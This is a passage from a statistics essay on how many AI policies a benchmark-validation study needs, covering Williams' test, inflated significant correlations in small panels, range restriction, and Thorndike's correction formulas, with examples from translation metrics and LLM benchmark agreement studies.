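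Dean Eckles and André Kretzschmar later reported a bug in the code. Schönbrodt and Perugini had meant to define the 0.1 margin on Fisher's scale, but a misplaced parenthesis put it on the ordinary scale. According to *corEvol*, the repository for the corrected code, the published figures are correct for a margin on the ordinary scale, which Schönbrodt and Perugini now prefer. A margin on Fisher's scale requires about 260 observations whatever the true correlation. The simulations start at 20 observations, so they do not cover the panel sizes common in alignment research. Schönbrodt and Perugini's criterion is also stricter than most validation studies need, because a team that tests its panel once only needs that one estimate to be close.

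### Showing that one benchmark predicts better than another

Suppose benchmarks A and B correlate with the same outcome at 0.80 and 0.60 across 15 policies. The 95% intervals (0.49 to 0.93 and 0.13 to 0.85) overlap widely, but the difference may still be hard to attribute to chance. Both correlations come from the same policies and outcome measurements, so an unusual policy often raises or lowers both. If it does, the difference between them varies less than the separate intervals suggest.

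Testing each correlation against zero does not settle the matter either. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, point out that one correlation can be significant and another not without any significant difference between them. With 15 policies, 0.52 is significant and 0.51 is not. They recommend Williams' test, which takes into account r₁₂, the correlation between the two benchmarks:

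t = (r₁ − r₂)√[(n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the benchmarks' correlations with the outcome, r̄ is their average, and K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. The p-value comes from a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom.

If A and B correlate with each other at 0.7, K is 0.182. The numerator is 0.20 × √(14 × 1.7) = 0.976, and the denominator is √(0.425 + 0.013) = 0.662. So t is 1.47 and the p-value is 0.17, which is not enough evidence to conclude that either benchmark is better. If A and B instead correlate at 0.9, t is 2.90 and the p-value is 0.01, although neither benchmark's correlation with the outcome has changed.

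The same factor determines how many policies a comparison needs. A calculation on Fisher's scale gives the approximate panel sizes for detecting a true difference between 0.8 and 0.6 with 80% power:

- 74 policies if the benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.5
- 50 policies if they correlate at 0.7
- 18 policies if they correlate at 0.9

A team that tested each benchmark on a separate panel would need about 100 policies per panel. Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Distinguishing 0.8 from 0.7 takes about 165 policies when the benchmarks correlate at 0.7.

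García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, compared ten tests for this problem in simulations. Five had false-positive rates too far from the intended 5%. The other five had almost identical power, and Williams' test had the most accurate false-positive rate. None of them worked well with every kind of non-normal data, and the smallest simulated sample had 20 observations. Deutsch and colleagues' permutation test did better than Williams' on 16 summarisation systems, but it requires scores for individual items. Williams' test needs only three correlations and the sample size, and *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) provides free software and a website that calculate it. Readers usually can't use it to check published comparisons, however, because papers rarely report the correlation between the two predictors, as García‐Pérez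 notes.

Another option is to bootstrap the difference between the two correlations, calculating both in every resample. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares two predictors of whether language models fail together, and its appendix gives intervals for the difference between their correlations.

Proper significance tests often fail to show which metric is better. Graham and Baldwin applied Williams' test to a 2012 competition between automatic measures of translation quality. Only 34% of the measures significantly outperformed BLEU, the established standard, for a given language pair, and none did so for every pair. Mahbub and Biswas compared their score with a classifier's ordinary accuracy as predictors, and the correlations on one dataset were 0.75 and 0.80. They found no significant difference and called the two "statistically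 equivalent". But a study with 44 models would often miss even a difference of 0.2 between the correlations if the predictors correlated with each other at 0.7.

### Why significant results from small panels are too high

With nine policies, only correlations of at least 0.67 are significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, about 12% of studies will find a significant positive correlation, and those correlations will average about 0.75. If the true correlation is 0.5, about 29% will, with an average of 0.77. The significant results are nearly the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only them learns little about the true correlation. Selecting for significance causes the exaggeration, since the average over all studies would be close to the true correlation.

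The error carries over into the next study. A team that believed the figure of 0.75 would plan a panel of 12 policies, which would have a 15% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

Choosing the best of several metrics has a similar effect. Suppose a team tries 20 unrelated metrics on nine policies, and none of the metrics truly correlates with the outcome. Each has a 2.5% chance of reaching a correlation of +0.67, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%. Real metrics usually overlap, which lowers this figure. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests and nine policies, a correlation would then have to reach 0.87 to be significant.

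Correcting for multiple tests reduces power in larger panels too. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) covers 79 language models and includes a power simulation at the usual significance threshold and at that threshold divided by 63, the number of correlations in one of its analyses. By the formula for Pearson's correlation, the minimum detectable correlation with 79 models is 0.31 at the usual threshold and 0.45 at the stricter one.

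A correction of this kind tests only whether the winning metric is related to the outcome, not whether it is better than the runner-up. Mahbub and Biswas compared their score with other metrics that need no data from the new setting. Their score had the highest average correlation, 0.715, and the next best, a variant of the same idea, had 0.709. That gap is far too small to predict which would come first on a new set of models.

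### Are ten models enough?

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) recommend using at least ten models, and preferably more, in studies that correlate one benchmark with another. They analysed over 50 benchmarks and 200 models. When they drew random subsets of models, the standard deviation of the Kendall correlations approached 0.25 for the smallest subsets. They also advise sampling models from the whole range of quality. Their software package, BenchBench, applies their advice.

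This procedure makes larger panels look more precise than they are. The subsets come from a fixed pool of models, so large subsets share many members, which partly explains why their correlations are similar. With ten new models, Bonett and Wright's formula gives a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.84 around a Kendall correlation of 0.6. At those limits, the two benchmarks would rank 58% or 92% of model pairs the same way.

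Ten is a more reasonable minimum for the kind of study Perlitz and colleagues had in mind. They compared seven general benchmarks using 20 randomly chosen models, and the Kendall correlations were between 0.57 and 0.87 for all but one of the 21 pairs. If the data are normal, these correspond to Pearson correlations between 0.78 and 0.98, and a study with ten models can detect a correlation of 0.79. Benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing correlate this strongly, but a safety benchmark and a separately measured behaviour may not. If their true correlation were 0.5, a study with ten models would detect it only about 30% of the time.

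*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) cited this advice in choosing 15 models. The study ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on them, including one in which a model plays a con artist asking for donations, and compared the rankings. Eight of the tests gave reliable scores, and the average Spearman correlation between them was 0.25.

They calculated a standard error of about 0.27 for a correlation near zero, and considered this small enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none. It is barely small enough for a single pair of tests, since the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.25 runs from −0.31 to 0.68. Averaging over the 28 pairs narrowed the interval to between 0.00 and 0.50. The interval would have been less than half as wide if the pairs had been independent, but they all used the same 15 models. Even so,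 the upper limit is below 0.7, the level the authors use as a reference for two measures of the same thing. Fifteen models were therefore enough to support their main conclusion, that the tests do not all measure a single ability.

Their more specific findings are less certain. Six of the eight tests correlated significantly with general capability, five positively and one negatively. Chance is unlikely to explain so many, but only one would survive a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, so the data do not establish which of the others depend on capability. They also tried 18 ways of grouping the tests to explain why some agreed more than others. The best grouping had a p-value of 0.021, which rose to 0.23 after they corrected for the number of groupings. More models would not fully solve this problem, because the sample for that analysis was the eight tests.

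The evidence is weakest for the most capable models, which are regulators' main concern, according to the paper. The average correlation between tests was 0.00 among the five models classed as frontier models, compared with 0.35 among the other ten. With five models, the standard error of a single Spearman correlation near zero is 0.5.

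## What happens when the policies are all of similar quality?

A benchmark usually correlates less with an outcome when the policies in the panel are of similar quality, so a study needs more policies to detect the relationship. How much the correlation drops depends on the spread ratio, u, which is the standard deviation of scores in the panel divided by the standard deviation in the target population. The target population is the set of policies the study's conclusion is about. If a study includes only leading models but draws conclusions about models in general, its spread ratio is below 1.

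### Why a narrow range weakens the correlation

Suppose that in the target population, benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, outcomes have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the two correlate at 0.8. The best-fitting line then rises by 0.4 outcome points for each benchmark point. The outcomes of individual policies scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 3 points.

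Suppose researchers choose policies whose scores have a standard deviation of only 5 points. The line and the scatter stay the same, so a policy that scores ten points higher still has an outcome four points better on average. But differences in score explain less of the variation in outcomes, because they contribute a variance of (0.4 × 5)² = 4, compared with 16 before, while the scatter still contributes 9. The standard deviation of the outcomes is √13, or 3.6, and the correlation is 2/3.6 = 0.55. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the variances would be 1 and 9, and the correlation would be 0.32.

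If ρ is the correlation in the target population, the correlation in the panel is

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

The formula applies when researchers select policies by benchmark score, the relationship is a straight line, and the scatter is the same at every score. It doesn't require a normal distribution. The table gives the correlation in the panel, with the number of policies needed for 80% power in brackets.

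| Spread ratio | True correlation 0.6 | True correlation 0.8 | True correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 (20) | 0.80 (10) | 0.90 (7) |
| 0.75 | 0.49 (31) | 0.71 (14) | 0.84 (9) |
| 0.5 | 0.35 (62) | 0.55 (24) | 0.72 (13) |
| 0.25 | 0.18 (229) | 0.32 (77) | 0.46 (35) |

A panel of ten policies has 83% power to detect a true correlation of 0.8 if the policies vary as much as the target population. Power falls to 38% at half that spread and 14% at a quarter.

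If scores in the target population follow a normal distribution, studying only the top quarter of policies cuts the spread by about half. The spread ratio is 0.60 for the top half of policies, 0.49 for the top quarter and 0.41 for the top tenth. A true correlation of 0.8 would therefore fall to 0.55 in the top quarter and 0.48 in the top tenth.

The wide-range and narrow-range correlations are both correct, but they apply to different choices. Someone choosing between two random policies from the whole population would pick the better one 80% of the time by going with the higher score. Within the narrower group, where the correlation is 0.55, they would pick the better one 69% of the time. A company choosing among leading models needs the second figure. If a study tests only a narrow panel but draws a conclusion about a wider population, researchers can try to correct the correlation, as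 the next section describes.

### Noise matters more in a narrow range

Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences between policies. The rest is noise from sources such as the particular test items or randomness in a model's responses. Suppose noise makes up 10% of the variance in a wide panel, so the reliability is 0.9. If the standard deviation of measured scores in another panel is half as large, the total variance is a quarter as large. With the same amount of noise, noise makes up 40% of that variance, and the reliability is 0.6.

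Noise lowers a correlation because it is unrelated to anything real. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the observed correlation is

r = ρ√(rel_x · rel_y)

where ρ is now the correlation between the error-free values, and rel_x and rel_y are the reliabilities of the benchmark and the outcome. With an error-free correlation of 0.8, two reliabilities of 0.9 give an observed correlation of 0.72, which takes 13 policies to detect with 80% power. Two reliabilities of 0.6 give 0.48, which takes 32.

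This effect may add to the drop that the restriction formula predicts, depending on how researchers chose the panel. If they selected policies by the same scores they are correlating, the selection reduced the noise along with the real differences, and the formula is already correct. If the policies are similar for another reason, such as having been released in the same month, the noise stays the same. Suppose the measured correlation in the population is 0.8 and the benchmark's reliability is 0.9. If the spread of measured scores is halved while the noise stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.42, not the 0.55 that the formula predicts, and the study needs 43 policies instead of 24.

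In alignment studies, outcomes are often much noisier than benchmark scores. For the eight invented policies, noise from the choice of prompts was well under 1% of the variance in benchmark scores. Their outcomes had a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. If reviewers had checked 1,000 working sessions per policy, sampling noise would make up 8% of the variance in outcomes, or 31% if the standard deviation were half as large. If they had checked only 100 sessions per policy, sampling noise would make up 78% of the variance at the original standard deviation, and no benchmark could be expected to correlate with the measured outcomes above about 0.47.

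Selecting policies by benchmark score also makes the outcome measure less reliable, because it narrows the range of outcomes. The same problem arises in hiring, where employers can measure job performance only for the applicants they hired. Brown, Oswald and Converse (2017), in *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction*, give an example in which hiring halves the spread of test scores. The correlation between test and performance is 0.53 among all applicants but 0.30 among those hired, and the reliability of the performance ratings drops from 0.69 to 0.60.

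*Signal and Noise* (2025) applies a similar idea to 30 language model benchmarks, using 375 open-weight models. Signal is a benchmark's ability to separate better models from worse ones, and noise is how much its scores vary randomly between training steps. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio were more reliable for making decisions from small experiments. Averaging results over several checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) reduced the noise.

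### Translation and summarisation metrics among similar systems

An early, well-documented case of correlations falling in narrow panels comes from machine translation. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a yearly competition that tests automatic metrics against human ratings of translation systems. In 2019, the best metrics correlated with human ratings at 0.9 or higher for many language pairs. The organisers then recalculated the correlations for only the top N systems by human rating, reducing N step by step to four. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that in 7 of the 18 language pairs, the correlations fell as N decreased and were close to zero or negative with four systems left.

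The WMT organisers selected systems by the outcome instead of the metric. If the two are jointly normal, the restriction formula still works, with u as the ratio of the outcomes' standard deviations.

Mathur and colleagues pointed out that the pattern across languages did not fit one possible explanation, that the metrics could not judge high-quality translations. Correlations fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far below human quality, and rose for English–Chinese, where the best systems came close to it. Because correlations are also less stable with fewer systems, they calculated them for a moving window of four or eight systems, from the worst to the best, and found no consistent trend with quality.

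Results varied widely between groups of four consecutively ranked systems. For German–English translation, BLEU, the standard metric, correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation for the top four was −1. Such swings are unsurprising with only four systems, because if two normally distributed measures are unrelated, a sample of four is equally likely to produce any Pearson correlation between −1 and 1. Mathur and colleagues suggest that correlations in small groups may be low because the systems are close in quality. When human raters cannot tell a group of systems apart, the order of their ratings is largely chance, and no metric can predict it.

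Some metrics still worked much better than others among the best systems. The company Unbabel tested its own family of metrics, COMET, on the top five systems for each language pair in the 2019 data (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020, *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*). The average Kendall correlation was 0.65 for the best COMET model and 0.39 for BLEU, so COMET ranked 83% of pairs of systems correctly and BLEU 69%. The results varied widely between language pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.23 for COMET and 0.37 for BLEU, as expected when each correlation comes from five systems.

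In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) kept all the summarisation systems but compared only pairs with similar metric scores. They used the same panels of 16 and 25 systems as in their earlier work on confidence intervals. One of the metrics, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare a summary with a human-written one. In the panel of 16, its Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.77 over all pairs and 0.42 over the 20% of pairs with the closest metric scores.

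ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words rather than the word pairs counted by ROUGE-2, did worse. Over all pairs of systems, its Kendall correlations were 0.45 in the smaller panel and 0.73 in the larger one. For systems less than 0.5 points apart, they were 0.08 and 0.0. According to a survey by Deutsch and colleagues, researchers reported an average improvement of 0.5 points on this dataset, so ROUGE-1 was close to useless for the comparisons they most often made.

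ROUGE-1's correlation would fall among similar systems even if the metric were no worse at scoring them. In the panel of 16, the closest 20% of pairs were less than 0.5 points apart. If scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution, a metric with an overall Kendall correlation of 0.45 should have a correlation of about 0.09 on those pairs, almost exactly what Deutsch and colleagues found for ROUGE-1. BERTScore did better than the 0.26 that the same calculation gives for it, although there were only 24 of these pairs. Noise in the human ratings probably lowered the correlations on close pairs too. When Deutsch and colleagues recalculated the human ranking from two random sets of 100 inputs, the two versions had a Kendall correlation of at most about 0.85.

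### Outliers and overly wide panels

A panel can also be too varied, which makes a poor benchmark look good, because giving one terrible policy a low score can be enough to produce a high correlation. If a team adds a ninth, very weak policy to the eight invented ones, with a benchmark score of 30% and an outcome of 40% (the others average 73% and 80%), the Pearson correlation rises from 0.60 to 0.94. Even if the correlation among the original eight had been zero, the ninth policy would have raised it to 0.85.

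The rank correlations rise less, Spearman's from 0.64 to 0.75 and Kendall's from 0.43 to 0.56.

Mathur and colleagues found several outliers of this kind in the WMT data. They identified outliers from the human ratings alone, because an unusual combination of rating and metric score may be evidence that the metric is wrong. They divided each system's distance from the median rating by a robust estimate of the standard deviation, which is 1.483 times the median of these distances. They counted systems with a result above 2.5 as outliers.

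| Translation direction | Metric | Systems, with and without outliers | Pearson correlation with outliers | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 22, 20 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–German | BLEU | 22, 20 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 11, 9 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 11, 10 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Russian–English | YiSi-2 | 14, 13 | −0.34 | 0.71 |

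YiSi-2 scores a translation by comparing it with the original text rather than with a human translation. For English–German, its correlation of 0.92 with human ratings came almost entirely from two of the 22 systems. A confidence interval would not have revealed this dependence, since Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.97.

In the last two rows, removing an outlier raises the correlation, because the metric had given a bad system too high a score. Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers, because that would hide a real fault in the metric.

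Panels of language models often contain many weak policies instead of one or two, because they include models from several years. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks in its database. Benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, had a median correlation of 0.68, nearly as high as the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. Epoch AI warns that the range of release dates strongly affects these figures. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly.

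Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* estimates that a single dimension of general capability accounts for about half the variance in its benchmark data. If the models in a panel vary in capability, an alignment benchmark could therefore correlate with an outcome only because both depend on capability. Such a correlation would do little to help someone choose between two equally capable models.

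### Agreement between benchmarks among leading language models

Perlitz and colleagues used data up to January 2024 to show how a narrow range of model quality affects agreement between language model benchmarks. They compared Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of responses, with three other benchmarks. Agreement, measured by Kendall correlation, depended on whether they included the top 5, 10 or 15 models in the Arena. Across a larger set of benchmarks, agreement fell substantially as they limited the comparison to models nearer the top. Different benchmarks almost never had the same top three models.

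Comparing the top 5 models with the top 15 changes both the number of models and their spread. Perlitz and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing groups of the same size, drawn either at random or from neighbouring positions in the ranking. Correlations between benchmarks were lower for neighbouring models, and the gap was larger for smaller groups. The groups came from all parts of the ranking, so the cause was the models' similarity, not their high quality. Perlitz and colleagues also note that noise limits agreement between benchmarks. If a benchmark cannot reliably rank its top three models, its ranking of them will not consistently match another benchmark's.

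Newer studies with many more models found the same pattern. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measured agreement between benchmarks by their effective dimension, which is 1 if they all correlate perfectly and equals the number of benchmarks if they are uncorrelated. For k benchmarks with effective dimension d, the typical (root-mean-square) correlation between two of them is √[(k/d − 1)/(k − 1)]. The table shows the correlations this formula gives for Wang's results.

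| Benchmarks | Models | Effective dimension | Typical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 6 benchmarks | All 4,576 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 6 benchmarks | Top 10% | 3.94 | 0.32 |
| Extended set, 12 benchmarks | All 295 | 2.11 | 0.65 |
| Extended set, 12 benchmarks | Top half | 4.80 | 0.37 |
| LiveBench, 7 categories | All 37 | 2.63 | 0.53 |
| LiveBench, 7 categories | Top half | 4.74 | 0.28 |

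The similarity of the top models is enough to explain the fall in correlations on the Open LLM Leaderboard. If all six benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.69 and their scores were jointly normal, selecting the top 10% of models by average score would lower the correlations to about 0.19. The LiveBench result is weak evidence of any remaining agreement, because the top half contains just 19 models, and unrelated benchmarks would have a typical correlation of 0.24 by chance in a sample that small.

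Agreement did not fall in all of Wang's data. In a set of 31 varied benchmarks and 49 frontier models from Epoch AI, the typical correlation was 0.33 overall and 0.38 among the stronger models. Chance correlations are larger in smaller samples, so the true level of agreement may have barely changed. All 49 models were already fairly strong, so selecting the best of them probably narrowed the range less.

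There is less evidence about alignment. The persuasion tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared agreed less among frontier models than among weaker ones, as expected under range restriction. But the comparison included only five frontier models, so the difference could be due to chance.

Scores can also bunch together because a benchmark is too easy, even when the models differ a great deal. *FrontierMat* (2026) introduces a difficult benchmark for materials research and compares it with MaScQA, an easier one on which top models score close to 100%. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA but were 18.7 percentage points apart on the new benchmark. A validation study that used MaScQA would have almost no score differences to relate to any outcome. When a benchmark is too easy, a harder one can restore the spread without any change to the panel.

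### When a narrow range raises the correlation

The restriction formula assumes that the scatter around the line is the same at all scores. If the scatter is smaller among strong policies, selecting only those policies can raise the correlation. In the earlier example, halving the spread of scores lowered the correlation from 0.8 to 0.55 because outcomes still scattered around the line by 3 points. If they scattered by only 1 point among the selected policies, the correlation would instead rise to 0.89.

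Selecting policies by something other than the benchmark score can also raise the correlation between score and outcome. Suppose that capable policies score higher on an honesty benchmark because they recognise more false statements, but have worse outcomes because they take on work with more opportunities to mislead. In a simple version, the score is honesty plus capability, and the outcome is honesty minus capability. If honesty and capability are uncorrelated and have equal standard deviations, the correlation between score and outcome is zero. If the panel has half the standard deviation in capability but the same standard deviation in honesty, the correlation is 0.6. This benchmark would be much more useful for choosing among equally capable policies than the correlation across all policies would indicate.

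Clear examples are harder to find in real data. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) sorted the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by average score and calculated the effective dimension within a moving window of 500 models. The effective dimension fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. It still fell when they gave every benchmark the same variance within each window. They conclude that benchmark scores become more positively correlated as models improve, until the very top.

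Effective dimension depends on squared correlations, so strong negative correlations lower it just as much as strong positive ones. Models in the same window have similar average scores, so a model that scores higher on one benchmark tends to score lower on others. Some of the apparent agreement between benchmarks in the upper middle could therefore be a trade-off.

Sha and Zhao also found a correlation that changed sign in a subset of models. MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, had a Spearman correlation of about 0.5 across all 4,576 models. In a subset of 188 models with public detailed results, it was −0.64 (95% confidence interval −0.71 to −0.54). Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to differences in model size. Their results don't fit this explanation well, because the correlation was still 0.32 in the full set and −0.63 in the subset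 after adjusting for size. The subset contained a disproportionate number of well-known models, which may explain the negative correlation. If models can become well known by being good at either mathematics or multi-step reasoning, the well-known models that are weak at one will tend to be strong at the other.

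## Can a correlation be corrected for a narrow range?

A formula can estimate how strongly a benchmark would correlate with an outcome among policies more varied than those in the panel. It requires an estimate of how much more varied those policies are, assumes that the relationship between score and outcome stays the same outside the panel, and cannot make a small study more informative.

The problem is familiar from admissions tests. A university sees the grades only of students it admitted, so a study of its entrance test has no outcomes for most applicants with low scores. The statistician Karl Pearson published formulas for the effect of selection in 1903, and the psychologist Robert Thorndike used them in 1949 to correct the correlations of selection tests. The corrections have always met with some suspicion, and Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive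 validity of a selection test*, quote a phrase for it, "armchair magnification". They also quote the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it ranks the people it selected.

### Thorndike's three cases

Below, r is the correlation in the panel and R is the estimated correlation in the target population. U is a variable's standard deviation in the target population divided by its standard deviation in the panel, which is the inverse of the spread ratio u. The subscript on U shows which variable is meant.

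| Case | Basis for choosing the panel | Spread required from the target population | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Benchmark score | Outcome | R = √[1 − (1 − r²)/U_y²] |
| II | Benchmark score | Benchmark score | R = rU/√[1 + r²(U² − 1)] |
| III | A third variable, z | The third variable | R = [r_xy + r_xz·r_yz(U_z² − 1)] / √{[1 + r_xz²(U_z² − 1)][1 + r_yz²(U_z² − 1)]} |

Case II is the most widely used. If researchers choose policies by benchmark score alone, the line relating outcome to score has the same slope in the panel as in the target population, and outcomes scatter around it by the same amount. With s for standard deviations in the panel and S for those in the target population, these two conditions are

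r·s_y/s_x = R·S_y/S_x

s_y²(1 − r²) = S_y²(1 − R²)

Dividing the first equation by the square root of the second removes the outcome's standard deviations and leaves

R/√(1 − R²) = U·r/√(1 − r²)

The fraction r/√(1 − r²) is the spread in outcomes that the score explains divided by the spread it leaves unexplained. Widening the range of scores by a factor of U multiplies this fraction by U. Setting the result equal to R/√(1 − R²) and solving for R gives the formula in the table. In the previous section's example, halving the spread of scores lowered a correlation from 0.8 to 0.55, and Case II with U = 2 restores it to 0.8.

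Case I assumes only equal scatter. It rarely helps in alignment research, because a team that knew the outcomes for the whole target population would have little need for a correction.

A correction can be checked on data where the full-range correlation is known. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. Their scores correlated at 0.66. Among those with SAT scores above 1200, the standard deviation of SAT scores was 51% of that in the full group, and the correlation was 0.43. Case II corrects this to 0.68, close to the full-group value. It does much worse when people are selected on both tests. Among those who also scored above 29 on the ACT, the correlation was 0.25, and Case II raises it only to 0.48. A separate formula for selection on both variables gives 0.71.

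### When a third variable chose the panel

Case III applies when researchers pick their panel of models from the top of a general leaderboard, because the leaderboard score is then the third variable, z. They are more likely to do this than to choose models by their scores on the benchmark under study, which is rare.

Suppose that in such a panel the benchmark and the outcome correlate at 0.2, each correlates at 0.5 with the leaderboard score z, and the standard deviation of z is twice as large in the target population (U = 2). In the panel, each variable has a variance of 1 in standard units. Doubling the standard deviation of z raises its variance by 3. Since the benchmark moves by 0.5 units for each unit of z, its variance rises by 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, and so does the outcome's. The covariance between them rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75, from 0.2 to 0.95. The corrected correlation is therefore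 0.95/1.75 ≈ 0.54.

Case II would give the wrong answer here. The benchmark's standard deviation is √1.75 = 1.32 times as large in the target population as in the panel, and entering that ratio as U gives a corrected correlation of only 0.26.

Most of the corrected correlation of 0.54 comes from the leaderboard score. Among policies with the same leaderboard score, the correlation between benchmark and outcome is (0.2 − 0.25)/0.75 = −0.07. The benchmark would look useful across the wider population but would not help in choosing between two equally capable policies.

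Case III can also lower a correlation. In the previous section's honesty example, narrowing the range of capability raised the correlation from zero to 0.6. Case III, with capability as the third variable, correctly brings it back to zero, while Case II raises it further to 0.69.

Hunter, Schmidt and Le point out in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (2006) that researchers can rarely use Case III because they seldom know enough about the third variable. Employers do not keep usable records of why they hired people. AI researchers are better placed when they choose a panel from a public leaderboard, because it also lists the scores of the models they left out.

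Zimmermann and colleagues simulated a medical school that admits students by the sum of an entrance test score and their school grades. Among 1,000 applicants, the test correlated with later success at 0.6, grades correlated with success at 0.2, and the test and grades were uncorrelated. When the school admitted 20% of applicants, the correlation between test and success among those admitted was 0.37 in their illustrative sample. Over 1,000 simulations, the Case II correction underestimated the true correlation by 0.10 on average, even after an adjustment for grades, while the Case III correction underestimated it by only 0.01.

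Two methods that treat the rejected applicants' outcomes as missing data were about as accurate as Case III. They use the individual scores of everyone who applied to estimate what the correlation would be if no outcomes were missing. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a study that tested one of these methods on learner drivers. People who failed the theory test took the practical test anyway, so the method's estimate could be compared with the true correlation, and it was close. A team could use such a method with benchmark scores for 200 policies and outcomes for 15, provided that the choice of the 15 depended only on variables in the data.

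### Correction makes the interval wider

A correlation of 0.3 among ten policies has a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.78. Researchers can get an interval for the corrected correlation by applying the Case II formula to both limits. With U = 2, the estimate rises to 0.53 and the interval runs from −0.66 to 0.93. Of two policies picked at random, the one with the higher score would have the better outcome 27% of the time at the lower limit and 88% of the time at the upper limit.

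| U | Corrected correlation | 95% interval, 10 policies | 95% interval, 40 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.30 | −0.41 to 0.78 | −0.01 to 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.43 | −0.55 to 0.88 | −0.02 to 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.53 | −0.66 to 0.93 | −0.03 to 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.69 | −0.80 to 0.97 | −0.04 to 0.90 |

All of these intervals include zero. The Case II correction leaves a correlation of zero unchanged and keeps all other values in the same order, so a corrected interval includes zero exactly when the original does. The correction therefore can't make a nonsignificant correlation significant.

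A common mistake is to treat the corrected correlation as an observed one. With 15 policies, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a p-value of 0.28. If a team corrects it to 0.53 and runs the usual test on that number, the p-value drops to 0.04, although the team has collected no new data.

*Direct Selection* recommends a bootstrap for estimating the sampling variance of a corrected correlation, but bootstraps are unreliable with so few policies. For studies without raw data, it suggests multiplying the standard error by the same factor as the correlation. With ten policies and U = 2, this gives an interval from −0.66 to 1.73, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. Correcting each limit of the uncorrected correlation's interval separately avoids this problem.

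These intervals treat U as known. The panel's standard deviation can be calculated from the policies tested, but the target population's is often a guess. If U could be anything from 1.5 to 3, the results from the ten policies are compatible with correlations from −0.80 to 0.97.

Case III uses three correlations from the panel, all of them uncertain. With ten policies, a correlation of 0.5 with the leaderboard score has a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.86. Even 100 observations leave considerable error. In a simulation by Zimmermann and colleagues in which a school admitted 100 students, 95% of the Case III estimates fell between 0.24 below and 0.15 above the true correlation.

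### Correcting rank correlations

Many AI studies report Spearman's or Kendall's correlation, and the correction formulas do not apply directly to either. Ten policies are ranked from 1 to 10 whether they are nearly identical or very different, so the ranks contain no information about the policies' spread.

If scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation can be converted into the Pearson correlation that goes with it. For a Spearman correlation r_s and a Kendall correlation τ, the conversions are

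r = 2 sin(πr_s/6) and r = sin(πτ/2)

Researchers can correct the result for range restriction and then convert it back with

r_s = (6/π) arcsin(R/2) and τ = (2/π) arcsin(R)

For example, a Kendall correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.31. With U = 2, Case II raises it to 0.54, which corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.37. The share of pairs in which the higher scorer has the better outcome rises from 60% to 68%. Applying Case II directly to a Kendall correlation overcorrects it, especially for strong correlations. With U = 2, a Kendall correlation of 0.5 should become 0.70, but direct application gives 0.76.

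These conversions assume normal data, but selecting the top quarter of a normal population leaves a skewed group. The conversion is therefore only approximate in the panel, even when it is exact in the target population. Researchers also often choose rank correlations because their data are not normal.

The choice of scale also affects the corrected value of a rank correlation, even though it doesn't affect the rank correlation itself. Suppose three policies score 50%, 90% and 99%, and a panel includes only the top two. In percentage points, the full range is 5.4 times as wide as the panel's. On a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, it is 1.9 times as wide. A team that corrects a rank correlation should therefore choose a scale on which the relationship is roughly linear, and justify the choice.

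### Do panels of AI policies meet the assumptions?

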